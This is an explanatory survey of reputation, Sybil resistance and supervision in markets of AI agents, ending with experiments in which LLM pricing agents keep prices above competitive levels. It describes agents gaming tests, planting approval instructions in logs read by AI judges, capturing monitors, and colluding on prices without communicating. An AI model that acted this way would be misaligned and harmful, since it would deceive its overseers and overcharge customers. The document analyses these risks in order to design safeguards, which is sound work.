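Keppo and colleagues defend measuring prices by arguing that elevated prices harm consumers whatever causes them, and that nobody can reliably observe a model's reasoning. This is a fair way to measure harm, but the choice of remedy still depends on the cause. Hiding sellers' prices from their rivals would weaken punishment for price cuts, but would do little about sellers who never react to those cuts.

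### A good name as security

By the same calculation, future profits can keep a seller honest. Suppose a translation agent earns its owner $10 on each honest job, one job per period. If it takes the fee and returns gibberish, it earns $30, but the bad review means nobody hires it again. Cheating gains $20 once and loses $10 in every later period. Since profit after cheating is zero, the threshold discount factor is 20/30, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future jobs are worth $90 today, more than the $20 gained by cheating, so the owner has good reason to keep the agent honest.

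If names are free and buyers treat new ones like old ones, whitewashing removes this reason. The owner can earn $30 on every job instead of $10, so even a very patient owner won't be deterred.

Buyers can restore the deterrent by treating new names worse than established ones, perhaps by paying them less for their first job. A seller that cheated and returned under a new name would bear this loss one period later, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the loss must be at least $22 to outweigh the $20 gain from cheating. Honest newcomers would bear it too. An owner who planned to stay for years would accept it, but one who wanted only two jobs, worth $19 in total today, would stay away.

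### The price of cheap pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask whether a better arrangement could spare honest newcomers. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but anyone can change names for free. Each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

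If names were fixed, players could sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period. When new names are free, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. In principle, the players could still get full cooperation by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. But one vandal or one mistaken keystroke would then end all cooperation, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

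Requiring newcomers to pay dues is more robust. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. Compared with mutual cooperation, cheating lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the veteran's by only 1. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per period is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. This is about 0.95 if players stay for ten periods on average (α = 0.1) and about 0.89 if they stay for five (α = 0.2).

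Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better. For a name to be worth keeping, veterans must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, and a transfer from newcomers to veterans is the least wasteful way to create this gap. Starting newcomers on small, low-stakes deals would waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. Most cooperation therefore survives when names are easy to replace, but honest newcomers suffer a loss they did nothing to deserve. The loss grows with turnover, and would presumably be larger in a market where developers launch new agents every week.

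An entry fee makes the dues explicit. The fee need not waste anything if the market shares the proceeds among participants, although those who leave early won't get their money back. Choosing the amount is the harder problem. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which each dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats shuts out the poor. The market could instead take a deposit that cheats forfeit, but somebody would have to judge who had cheated.

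Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers." An intermediary checks each person's true identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains a letter and carbon paper, so that the signature is copied onto the unread letter. A cheat could return under an uncertified name, but nobody would trust it. The scheme restores nearly full cooperation without dues or fees, as long as the intermediary can tell one person from another.

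### Why a network can't rule out false identities

Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that open networks need such an intermediary to exclude false identities altogether, though many of their designers would rather do without one.

A computer on an open network can identify others only by their messages, and one machine can send messages under many names. To check whether fifty names belong to fifty machines, the computer could send each name a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute to solve, and require all the answers within that minute. But a machine fifty times as fast as the slowest honest participant could solve them all. If the computer sent the puzzles at different times, even a slow machine could solve them one after another. The computer could also ask participants it already accepts to vouch for new ones, but an attacker who gets a few false names accepted can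 use them to vouch for more.

Douceur concludes that without a logically centralised authority, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how closely participants coordinate. Puzzles, fees and deposits can still limit how many false names an attacker can create, but like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, they least restrict the attackers with the most resources.

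*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that a central authority gives each party only one certificate. In practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which are expensive in a large system, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen certificates. With AI agents, the authority would have to certify owners rather than agents, since one owner may have good reasons to run a hundred agents.

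### Measuring trust from the asker's position

A market can also accept that false identities exist and try to make them useless. Suppose that every participant is a node in a network, and an arrow from one node to another records work that satisfied the client. A rule for scoring the nodes is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, show that no symmetric rule can resist false identities, except useless ones such as a rule that gives everybody the same score.

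This is because an attacker can invent a false node for every participant and copy every arrow between participants onto the false nodes. The network then has two identical halves. A symmetric rule can't distinguish them, so the attacker's copy of the best seller gets the same score as the real one.

But an attacker can't copy a buyer's own experience. In the example below, Ann wants to hire someone. Each number is the dollar value of satisfactory work that one party has received from the party its arrow points to.

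```
Ann ---5---> Ben ---4---> Carol
              |
              1
              |
              v
             Mal <--100--> Fay
```

Mal created a false identity, Fay, and the two have recorded $100 of work for each other that never took place. Mal also did $1 of real work for Ben. A symmetric rule might score each node by the total work on the arrows that point to it. A flow-based rule scores each node by how much could flow to it from Ann if no arrow can carry more than its number.

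| Node | Total work recorded | Maximum flow from Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 5 |
| Carol | 4 | 4 |
| Mal | 101 | 1 |
| Fay (false) | 100 | 1 |

Mal and Fay rank far above the honest sellers by total work but last by flow. Even if Mal recorded a million dollars of work with Fay or invented a thousand more identities, none of them would score above 1, because every route to them from Ann passes through the $1 arrow from Ben. To score higher, Mal would have to satisfy Ben, Carol or Ann with more real work. Post, Shah and Mislove use this method in Bazaar, a reputation system for online marketplaces, which calculates flows over the network of past successful trades.

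Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, note that maximum flow passes both of Cheng and Friedman's tests, because no false node scores higher than the attacker and none overtakes a node that had outscored the attacker. But the false nodes' scores can still add up, which leaves a gap in the protection. If Ann lets anyone with a score of 1 have $1 of work on credit, Mal can collect $50 through fifty false nodes. Ann could prevent this by calculating a single flow to all the candidates together, so that the nodes behind Mal share the same dollar.

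Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the sybil-proofness of accounting mechanisms*, reached a more pessimistic result, which also covers rules that start from the asker's position. Suppose a real newcomer does some work for Mal. If the rule gives this newcomer any credit with Ann, it must give the same credit to a false identity with the same record. Mal can therefore get work from Ann without doing any more in return. Stannat and colleagues object that this ignores the real work Mal did to get connected. Once they count that work against the attacker's gains, the impossibility result no longer holds, and they report that Seuken and Parkes agreed. A realistic aim is therefore to keep an attacker's gains in proportion to the real work it has done. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, similarly try to limit what false identities can gain rather than rule them out.

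Flow-based trust also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A good seller who has never worked for Ann, or for anyone connected to her, scores zero. It has to win a first client before it gets any credit under Ann's rule, which is another form of dues.

### When the agent behind a name can change

These models assume that whoever earned a record will also do the next job. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this assumption fails for language-model agents. They set out eight conditions for a working reputation system and argue that these agents don't meet them. The conditions include that identities must persist, past behaviour must predict future behaviour, a bad record must harm its holder and a new identity must be costly. An operator can change an agent's prompt, tools or memory as easily as its model, and a new prompt can change its character. Punishment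 leaves the model's weights unchanged, and anyone who controls the agent's memory can erase what it learned from the punishment.

An operator can whitewash a damaged name or put a cheaper model behind a trusted name. It can also clone somebody else's trusted agent and run an altered copy, which customers may trust because it behaves like the original. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is structurally unsuited to such agents, and that markets should constrain and monitor the agents' behaviour directly.

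They overstate some of the theory they rely on. They write that cooperation collapses when pseudonyms are free, but Friedman and Resnick find that most cooperation can survive. They also write that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman rule out only symmetric ones.

Hu and colleagues also set a stricter condition for punishment than deterrence requires. They argue that a bad record must be painful to the party that has it, and a model feels no pain. But in the translation example, it is the owner who has to care, since the owner chooses the model and collects the $10. Wiping the agent's memory doesn't restore the owner's lost income. Hu and colleagues consider a similar objection, that companies have reputations without having bodies, and reply that shareholders and managers bear the losses. The same reply applies to any agent with an identifiable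 owner, and they accept that sanctioning the operator works for today's services. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer and some agents end up with no owner, and a bad reputation would indeed deter nobody in such cases.

A record has to predict behaviour as well as deter cheating, and their argument is stronger on prediction. When an owner changes an agent's model or prompt, the old reviews still show how much business the owner stands to lose, but they are poor evidence of the new version's skill. The same is true of a restaurant's reviews when it hires a new chef, though the restaurant's owner has good reason to taste the food before serving it. An agent's owner may not be able to test the new version first, because model providers sometimes update their models without notice.

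A change of owner breaks the link more completely, since the buyer of a trusted name may intend to exploit it. But the chance to sell a name can also encourage good behaviour. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which owners who plan to leave the market protect their reputations so that they can sell their names.

Speed and copying may do more damage than either kind of change. The translation agent's owner stayed honest because cheating on one job put $90 of future income at risk. If the agent can take ten orders at once, it can cheat all ten customers before the first review appears. That earns $300, compared with $190 from doing the ten jobs honestly and keeping the name. Hu and colleagues also warn that an agent could build a record within hours through many small trades and then exploit it in a large one. A score earned on $10 jobs is therefore weak protection for a $5,000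 job. Limiting the orders an agent can have open, or holding its fees in escrow until the customer has checked the work, would reduce the gain from cheating.

To deal with hidden changes, Hu and colleagues propose configuration binding, a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, honest owners would then have to accept the worse treatment given to newcomers after every upgrade, and might put off useful ones. An agent's memory can also change with every job, so a strict rule would make it a permanent newcomer. Hu and colleagues don't specify how large a change should count. A market could partly avoid this problem by keeping separate records for the owner and for each version of the agent. The owner's record would preserve the incentive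 to behave well, and buyers could judge a new version on its own results.

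## Delegation and supervision in theory: how overseers are captured

A good record shows how an agent's earlier jobs turned out, but someone still has to check whether the present job is going well. Whoever does the work usually knows the most about that and may have reasons to withhold it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to someone who has different interests and can use private knowledge to serve them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most AI agents today arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change as agents come to act for many people and firms with unknown aims. In a market, an owner's wish for profit is already enough to cause the problem.

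### Hidden action and hidden information

Suppose a buyer hires a provider (an agent and its owner) to correct a list of addresses. Careful work costs the provider $6 in computing and passes the buyer's test 90% of the time. Careless work costs $1 and passes 50% of the time. The buyer sees only the test result, so the provider's effort is a hidden action. For a flat fee of $10, the provider earns $4 by being careful and $9 by being careless. If the buyer instead pays b dollars for a pass and nothing for a failure, careful work earns 0.9b − 6 on average and careless work earns 0.5b − 1, so careful work earns more once b exceeds $12.50.

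Payment by result can therefore buy effort, but the buyer pays about $11.25 on average for $6 of work, and a careful provider still goes unpaid one time in ten. The buyer also gets only what the test measures. If the test covers only postcodes, the provider does best to correct the postcodes and guess the street names. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem in AI systems as specification gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting loopholes in its stated objective.

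Payment by result is less effective against hidden information. Suppose a buyer needs a database cleaned, which costs the provider $200 if the records are messy and $100 if they are tidy, and only the provider can tell which they are. The database ends up clean either way, so the buyer cannot infer the cost from the result. A buyer who must have the job done therefore has to offer $200. If the records are tidy, the provider makes $100 because the buyer does not know they are tidy.

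### One task and three agents

These problems recur at every link in a chain of delegation. Suppose a publisher hires agent A for $500 to have a medical handbook translated and to keep the text confidential. A hires B for $400 to manage the job, and B hires C for $100 to translate the drug chapters.

The publisher first loses control of its authority. A gives B a key to the publisher's whole file store, and B passes the key to C, though C needs only three chapters. The publisher never chose C and may not know it exists.

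Information disappears in both directions. B shortens the instructions for C and leaves out the line about confidentiality. C flags a dosage table that it isn't sure about, but B sends A only the finished files and a note that the job is done. Even if each of the three handovers preserves a given instruction 95% of the time, the instruction reaches C only 86% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions a worker carries out without question. Today's models comply with nearly anything that doesn't trip a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain without any agent examining it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to query ambiguous requests, but queries take time, and a provider that earns a fixed fee per job has little reason to design agents that ask.

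Liability is hardest to recover. A wrong dose gets into print, and the publisher has to pulp $20,000 worth of books. C followed B's instructions, B relied on C, and A checked only that every chapter had arrived. If nobody can find C's owner, C risks at most its $100 fee. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues accept in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that no single agent may be fully responsible for what a group of them does. They point to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a whole instead of its individual employees. The nearest equivalent here would probably be to make A's owner liable to the publisher for the entire job. A's owner would then have a reason to check on B and C, although a $100 margin doesn't pay for much checking.

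### The price of an honest report

The buyer could hire a supervisor to inspect the work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published 1986) added such a supervisor to the principal-agent model and allowed it to form a coalition with the party it watches. Tirole argued that these coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

In the database example, suppose the supervisor finds proof that the records are tidy. It can show the proof to the buyer or claim to have found nothing, but it can't forge proof. The provider knows what the supervisor has found and can offer it a favour to keep quiet.

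1. A report would cut the provider's pay from $200 to $100, so the provider will spend up to $100 to prevent one.
2. Favours lose value on the way. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, assume that a favour worth $1 to the supervisor costs the giver $(1 + λ). The largest favour the provider can offer is therefore worth 100/(1 + λ) to the supervisor. If λ is 1, each dollar spent is worth 50 cents to the supervisor, and the limit is $50.
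3. The buyer must pay the supervisor at least that much for a report. In general, if the evidence would cost the provider Δ, the reward s must satisfy s ≥ Δ/(1 + λ).

With a $50 reward, the provider can't outbid the buyer, and the supervisor reports. The buyer pays $150 in total instead of $200, so this supervisor saves half as much as an incorruptible one would. If λ were zero, the reward would have to be $100 and the supervisor would save the buyer nothing. In both cases, the provider gives the supervisor no favour. Laffont and Tirole call attempted capture only the "tip of the iceberg" because organisations also bear the cost of the rules they adopt to prevent it.

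A larger stake raises the necessary reward and a higher λ lowers it. λ is higher when a cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, when the bribe takes the form of dinners that officials value less than the equivalent money, or when an official dislikes betraying the public. It is lower for a hint about a future job, which is legal in many places and hard to prove. Tirole suggested that the supervisor's attitude to risk also affects how well a secret deal works, and *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud et al., 2005) develops the idea. A buyer can reduce the necessary reward with spot checks. If one silence in ten is discovered and costs the supervisor $200, the expected loss from silence is $20, and a reward of $30 is enough.

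The contract can matter as much as the reward. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) finds that when a supervisor monitors effort, possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the reports are hard evidence. This might work by reversing the burden of proof. If the provider gets paid only when the supervisor proves that the work was careful, the provider gains nothing from the supervisor's silence. However, the supervisor could then demand money from honest providers by threatening to report that it found nothing.

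### Concentrated interests and limited discretion

A regulator stands between an industry and the public much as the supervisor stands between the provider and the buyer. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Laffont and Tirole explain that he built on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, in which members of a small group each have more at stake and so more reason to organise.

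Laffont and Tirole suggest a simple formula in which a group can offer its total stake minus a fixed cost for each member it collects from. Suppose a rule would earn four firms $1 million between them and cost a million customers $2 each. If collecting from each member costs $1.50, the customers can raise $500,000 and the firms almost the full $1 million. The firms can outbid the customers even though the rule costs customers twice what it earns the firms.

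In their model, a group's power depends not only on its willingness to pay but also on whether it gains from keeping Congress ignorant, because the agency can help a group only by withholding evidence from Congress. Rival groups don't necessarily offset each other. Each may pay to suppress different evidence, which can leave Congress knowing less than if only one of them had lobbied.

Their remedy is to reduce what interest groups have at stake. Suppose the database buyer can see what the provider spends, but not whether it could have spent less. The buyer could reimburse the spending and add half of any saving below $200. With tidy records, the provider spends $100, receives $150 and keeps $50 instead of $100. The supervisor's silence is now worth half as much to the provider, so the supervisor's reward can fall to $25. But the provider keeps only 50 cents of each dollar it saves, so it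 has less reason to economise. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture by producers leads to weaker incentives of this kind.

The same reasoning can justify limits on a regulator's discretion, which in their model means how far decisions depend on its reports. If the buyer paid $200 whatever the supervisor reported, nobody would pay for its silence, but its findings would be useless. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper on regulatory institutions, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), examines whether mistrust of regulators explains why the law restricts the instruments they can use. The answer depends partly on how much waste collusion causes and how well watchdog groups can challenge proposals at public hearings, so strong watchdog groups may be a reason to give the regulator more discretion.

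### When the supervisor is software

These capture models describe people and firms, so applying them to software is an inference. Because a language model can't enjoy a dinner or hope for a job, such inducements tempt its owner or operator instead. Three common arrangements also violate some of the capture models' assumptions.

The supervisor may run on the same model as the agent it watches. Tirole's reward gets the supervisor to report evidence it has found, but no reward can make it report an error it doesn't recognise. If three checkers each independently miss a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share a blind spot, all three can miss it up to 20% of the time.

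The watched party may also choose or pay the supervisor. Suppose an evaluation service makes $1 on each check, and a provider sends it 1,000 checks a month. An unwelcome report could cost the service $12,000 a year, far more than a $50 reward would bring in. Renewing the contract costs the provider almost nothing, because it has to hire some evaluator anyway. The renewal can therefore be worth far more to the service than the $100 that the report would cost the provider, a case that the formula with a positive λ excludes. The provider doesn't need to make a threat if the service can guess why earlier evaluators lost the account.

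Finally, the supervised party may write the evidence its supervisor relies on. If an agent keeps its own log of the sources it consulted, even an honest supervisor may accept sources the agent invented. The log could also contain text instructing the supervisor to approve the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that AI judges need protection against such manipulation. Requiring an agent to explain its actions in plain language only partly solves the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the action.

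Software supervisors also have an advantage. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Automated checks of simple facts often meet this condition. A buyer can also add jobs with known errors to the queue to see whether the supervisor reports the errors.

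### Substrate capture

Agents can gain influence over a market without approaching any supervisor. In a report for Australia's federal industry department, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute use the term "substrate" for the shared environment in which agents operate, including its registries, ratings and customs. Substrate capture occurs when some agents gain disproportionate influence over that environment, which then reinforces their advantage.

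Suppose ten translation agents join a new registry early. They rate one another highly, publish the tools that later agents will use, and treat checking only 2% of a text as normal. Newcomers and honest evaluators looking for a standard find theirs, and the evaluators then pass badly checked work because it meets that standard. The custom can outlast the agents that started it. Reid and colleagues describe how colluding agents could embed a favourable convention this way, and note that one party with many identities could do the same alone.

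Capture can also result from ordinary success. If buyers always pick the agent with the most reviews, an agent with ten reviews will beat a better one with none, and every sale widens the gap. Capable agents may also earn more, buy more computing power and become more capable. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which more capable agents struck better deals, but the rest of the loop is extrapolation. Their definition also makes early capture hard to tell from deserved success, since good agents attract customers and reviews too. A market operator would have to check whether the leading agents still do better work than newcomers given the same jobs.

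Proposed corrections include ceilings, redistribution and resets. Reid and colleagues think these are most practical for things the infrastructure itself records, such as reputation scores. But a reset would also erase honest records, and whoever had the power to order one would be worth capturing.

### What current proposals would fix

*Distributional AGI Safety* brings together many of the proposals for making delegation among agents safer. Tomašev and colleagues wrote it with a future network of highly capable agents in mind and acknowledge that many of the measures still need development.

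Traceable authority would help the publisher to find C. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, and so would any agent that it created. Logs that nobody could alter unnoticed would record each decision. These measures would address lost liability and make false identities harder to create. But the logs wouldn't show whether B passed on C's doubts about the dosage table unless those doubts were recorded, and they could still contain false statements. Someone must also issue the identities, and Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer for open networks and no party that could compel agents to use one. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, and the usual solution, making them expire quickly, doesn't work well for long-running agents.

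Verifiable completion addresses hidden action by holding payment in escrow until the work passes an agreed check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* observes that this suits mathematical proofs and some code, while open-ended research needs a trusted worker or expensive oversight. The check also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database or sent an email, so tasks with irreversible effects need tighter limits beforehand. For work that a simple program can't judge, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes an AI judge, but this reintroduces the problem of the supervisor.

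Stakes give an agent something to lose even if its owner is hard to sue. Before a high-consequence task, the agent deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. But the bond also raises what the agent would pay for the overseer's silence. By Tirole's condition with λ at 1, evidence that puts a $1,000 bond at risk requires a reward of $500 for an honest report. A larger bond therefore deters more misconduct but requires a larger reward to keep the overseer honest. Forfeited bonds would cover the reward, but paying the overseer from them would give it a motive to condemn innocent agents whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

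Independent checkers address shared blind spots and dependence on the watched party. If two checkers hold the same proof in the database example, the provider has to pay both to stay silent out of the same $100, so a reward of just over $25 each is enough to defeat the bribe. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges, under strict performance tests, and suggest that licensed auditors and insurers could compete to certify compliance. However, if the audited firms choose who certifies them, competition may favour the most lenient certifiers. Checkers from different companies may also share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data.

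Tomašev and colleagues also recommend hiding the exact thresholds that trigger an intervention, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Laffont and Tirole's work suggests that this secrecy makes it easier for a supervisor to take bribes for ignoring breaches, since outsiders who don't know the thresholds can't tell when a breach has been ignored. A second supervisor who knows the thresholds and reviews a sample of cases could reduce this risk.

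### Delegated votes

A panel of checkers might decide by majority vote and let busy members transfer their votes to better-informed colleagues. Under this system, called liquid democracy, delegates can usually transfer the votes they receive to someone else.

Suppose 100 panel members are each right 60% of the time, one expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everyone votes, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 100 delegate to the expert, the panel is right only 80% of the time. Each member has chosen someone more accurate, but the panel no longer benefits from combining many judgements.

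*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) proves that this problem is general. It studies voters in a network who face a question with a right answer and may delegate only to more competent neighbours. If each voter's choice depends only on their own neighbourhood, no delegation rule can both improve on direct voting in some large networks and avoid doing noticeably worse in others. A rule that caps how many votes one delegate can collect can do both under certain conditions, but it has to coordinate delegations across the network.

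If the 100 members share a model and always make the same mistakes, direct voting is right only 60% of the time, and delegating to the expert improves the result. But delegation also makes the panel easier to capture. A provider that wants its work approved would need to influence 51 members under direct voting, but only the expert after everyone has delegated. A cap on how many votes one delegate can hold spreads the votes out again, provided the expert can't collect them under several names.

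## Experiments on prices set by AI sellers

In theory, patient sellers can keep prices high without an agreement under some conditions, but low prices can be just as stable. Researchers test which prices real software settles on by letting programs compete in simulated markets whose competitive and monopoly prices they can calculate in advance.

### The standard laboratory market

Many of these experiments use the market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. The usual version works like Lee's four-seller market but has two sellers. Their products are similar and cost $1 each to supply, and a formula divides the customers between them.

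Economists call the formula logit demand. A seller that charges p dollars gets a weight of e^((2 − p)/0.25), buying nothing has a weight of 1, and customers divide in proportion to the weights. At a price of $1.47, a seller's weight is about 8.2, so two sellers at that price each get 47% of the customers (8.2/17.4). A seller that undercuts its rival by 10 cents gets about one and a half times as many customers as the rival, but not all of them.

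With two sellers and 100 customers, the benchmarks are as follows.

| Both sellers charge | Customers per seller | Customers who buy nothing | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (Nash price) | 47 | 6 | $22.29 |
| $1.93 (monopoly price) | 36.5 | 27 | $33.75 |

Using the same simulated market makes studies easy to compare, but it leaves out much of what happens in real markets. New sellers never enter, and demand stays the same unless the experimenter adds noise. The simulated customers don't complain, wait for a sale or notice that two shops keep raising their prices together. A high price in this market shows that a program can reach one under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often a program would do so for a shop with forty rivals and a thousand products.

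### Learning by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. It experiments a lot at first, then increasingly chooses the price that has been most profitable. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs reached prices above the competitive level when given enough time to learn, although nobody had told them to collude. They had learned to punish a rival's price cut with low prices of their own, and the punishment faded over several periods.

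The programs learn slowly. A program that chooses among 15 prices and remembers its own last price and its rival's has a table covering 225 situations, with 3,375 entries. It has to try each entry repeatedly while its rival's behaviour keeps changing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that several other trial-and-error programs needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle down. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than 11 years to get through 100,000 periods. Fish and colleagues add that competitors can easily exploit such programs.

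Other learning programs don't necessarily collude either. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them, not including Q-learning, pairing each with every other program and with a copy of itself. They used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so the competitive price is close to cost. After 10 million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near that level. Most of the exceptions involved one program, which kept its price near the maximum when it played against its copy.

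### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training period because they have already learned from huge amounts of text. Fish and colleagues, who last revised their paper in August 2026, first tested five models as lone sellers. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, so they used it for their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

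In each of 300 periods, an agent reads its instructions, its unit cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and a record of the last 100 periods. The record contains both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits. It also reads the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. The agent then explains its reasoning, updates these notes and sets a price. It isn't told the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and the two agents can't message each other.

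Fish and colleagues compared two instructions for a pricing agent. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first repeats the point about profit and warns against actions that "undermine profitability". The second permits risky or aggressive experiments and notes that undercutting the competitor typically increases sales volume. Neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

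Prices ended above the Nash level under both instructions, each tested in 21 runs. Under the second instruction, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods and each seller earned $28.62 per period, which puts the collusion index at about 0.55. Under the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first instruction whether a lower price typically sells more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials. The gap therefore doesn't come from extra knowledge supplied by the second instruction's reminder about sales.

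A shopkeeper could write either instruction in good faith, and questioning the model wouldn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no.

Firms wouldn't necessarily choose the instruction that leads to the highest prices, though. When one seller used the first instruction and its rival used the second, the rival charged less and earned more. A firm that experimented with its wording might find this out and start undercutting.

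In runs from spring 2025, Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents less patient by changing the second instruction to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was again $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans. Two fully rational sellers might not have lowered their prices either, because the threshold discount factor in this market is about 0.39. An agent can prefer earlier profit while still valuing next period's dollar at well over 39 cents.

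#### Planting a worry

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Their plans in the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. A measure of similarity in meaning classed 221 of these as expressing a wish to avoid one, and agents with the first instruction wrote 60% of the 221.

Still, a model's written reasons may be unrelated to the price it sets. Fish and colleagues tested the connection with a method they call implantation.

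1. They reset a finished run to the moment before one of its early periods.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run, and erased its insights.
3. They had the agent set its price again and compared the result with the original price.

Over 3,024 trials, the planted sentences raised prices by an average of 3.9 cents for a product that costs $1. When Fish and colleagues repeated the procedure with sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 3.8 cents. The content of the sentences therefore affected prices, even if erasing the insights also had an effect.

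The average price under the second instruction was 22 cents above the Nash price, so the effect is small by comparison. Planting one sentence may have less effect than a concern about price wars that recurs every period, but such concerns probably explain only part of the high prices.

Cutting prices was also less risky for the agents than their notes suggest. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the first instruction lowered theirs by only about 1 cent in the next period, on average, and agents with the second by even less. At the monopoly price, a seller that made such a cut for one period would gain about $4 per 100 customers and then lose about $1 to a response of this size. These averages come from ordinary price movements. A large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger reaction, which experimenters can test by forcing such a cut.

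#### Auctions and a newer model

Fish and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in repeated first-price auctions. The two bidders in each auction valued the item equally, so in theory each should bid its full value or a cent less, because the other could otherwise win by bidding slightly more. They told some pairs of bidders that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value in the first group and 0.6% in the second. The first group kept bids low without communicating, as a bidding ring does by agreement. One of the two bidders always wins, so the auctioneer received the rest of the item's value, about 77% in the first group and 99% in the second.

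In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had produced the highest prices. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, which gives a collusion index of about 0.43. A few low-profit runs pull the average down, and the index at the median profit is about 0.60. GPT-5.2 still charged well above the Nash price but didn't match GPT-4's near-monopoly profits under the same instruction. Because this test used only one instruction, it doesn't show whether newer models are as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

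### What the agent can see

The information a firm gives its agent may matter as much as the instruction. Bichler and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rebuild Fish and colleagues' experiment, and prices again ended near the monopoly level. They then changed parts of the set-up and ran each version five times.

Having the model choose from a list of 21 prices, or give a probability for each, made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the average price and the Nash price. Replacing the period-by-period record with a summary of how each price had performed had a similar effect. In the most heavily altered version, the model received only summaries, without its rival's price, and updated its price probabilities once every 50 periods. Prices then ended 13% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, at about $1.53.

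The share of the agents' notes that discussed the rival also fell, from 96–99% with full records and visible rival prices to 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices, when the agents wrote mainly about which prices had sold well. This fits the theory that collusion is harder when sellers can't observe each other, although results varied widely between runs. Hiding prices may not always help. In some of Bichler and colleagues' markets with differently configured agents, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

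In the market where the cheapest seller makes every sale, customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade with full records and visible prices, but 95% with summaries, hidden prices and infrequent updates.

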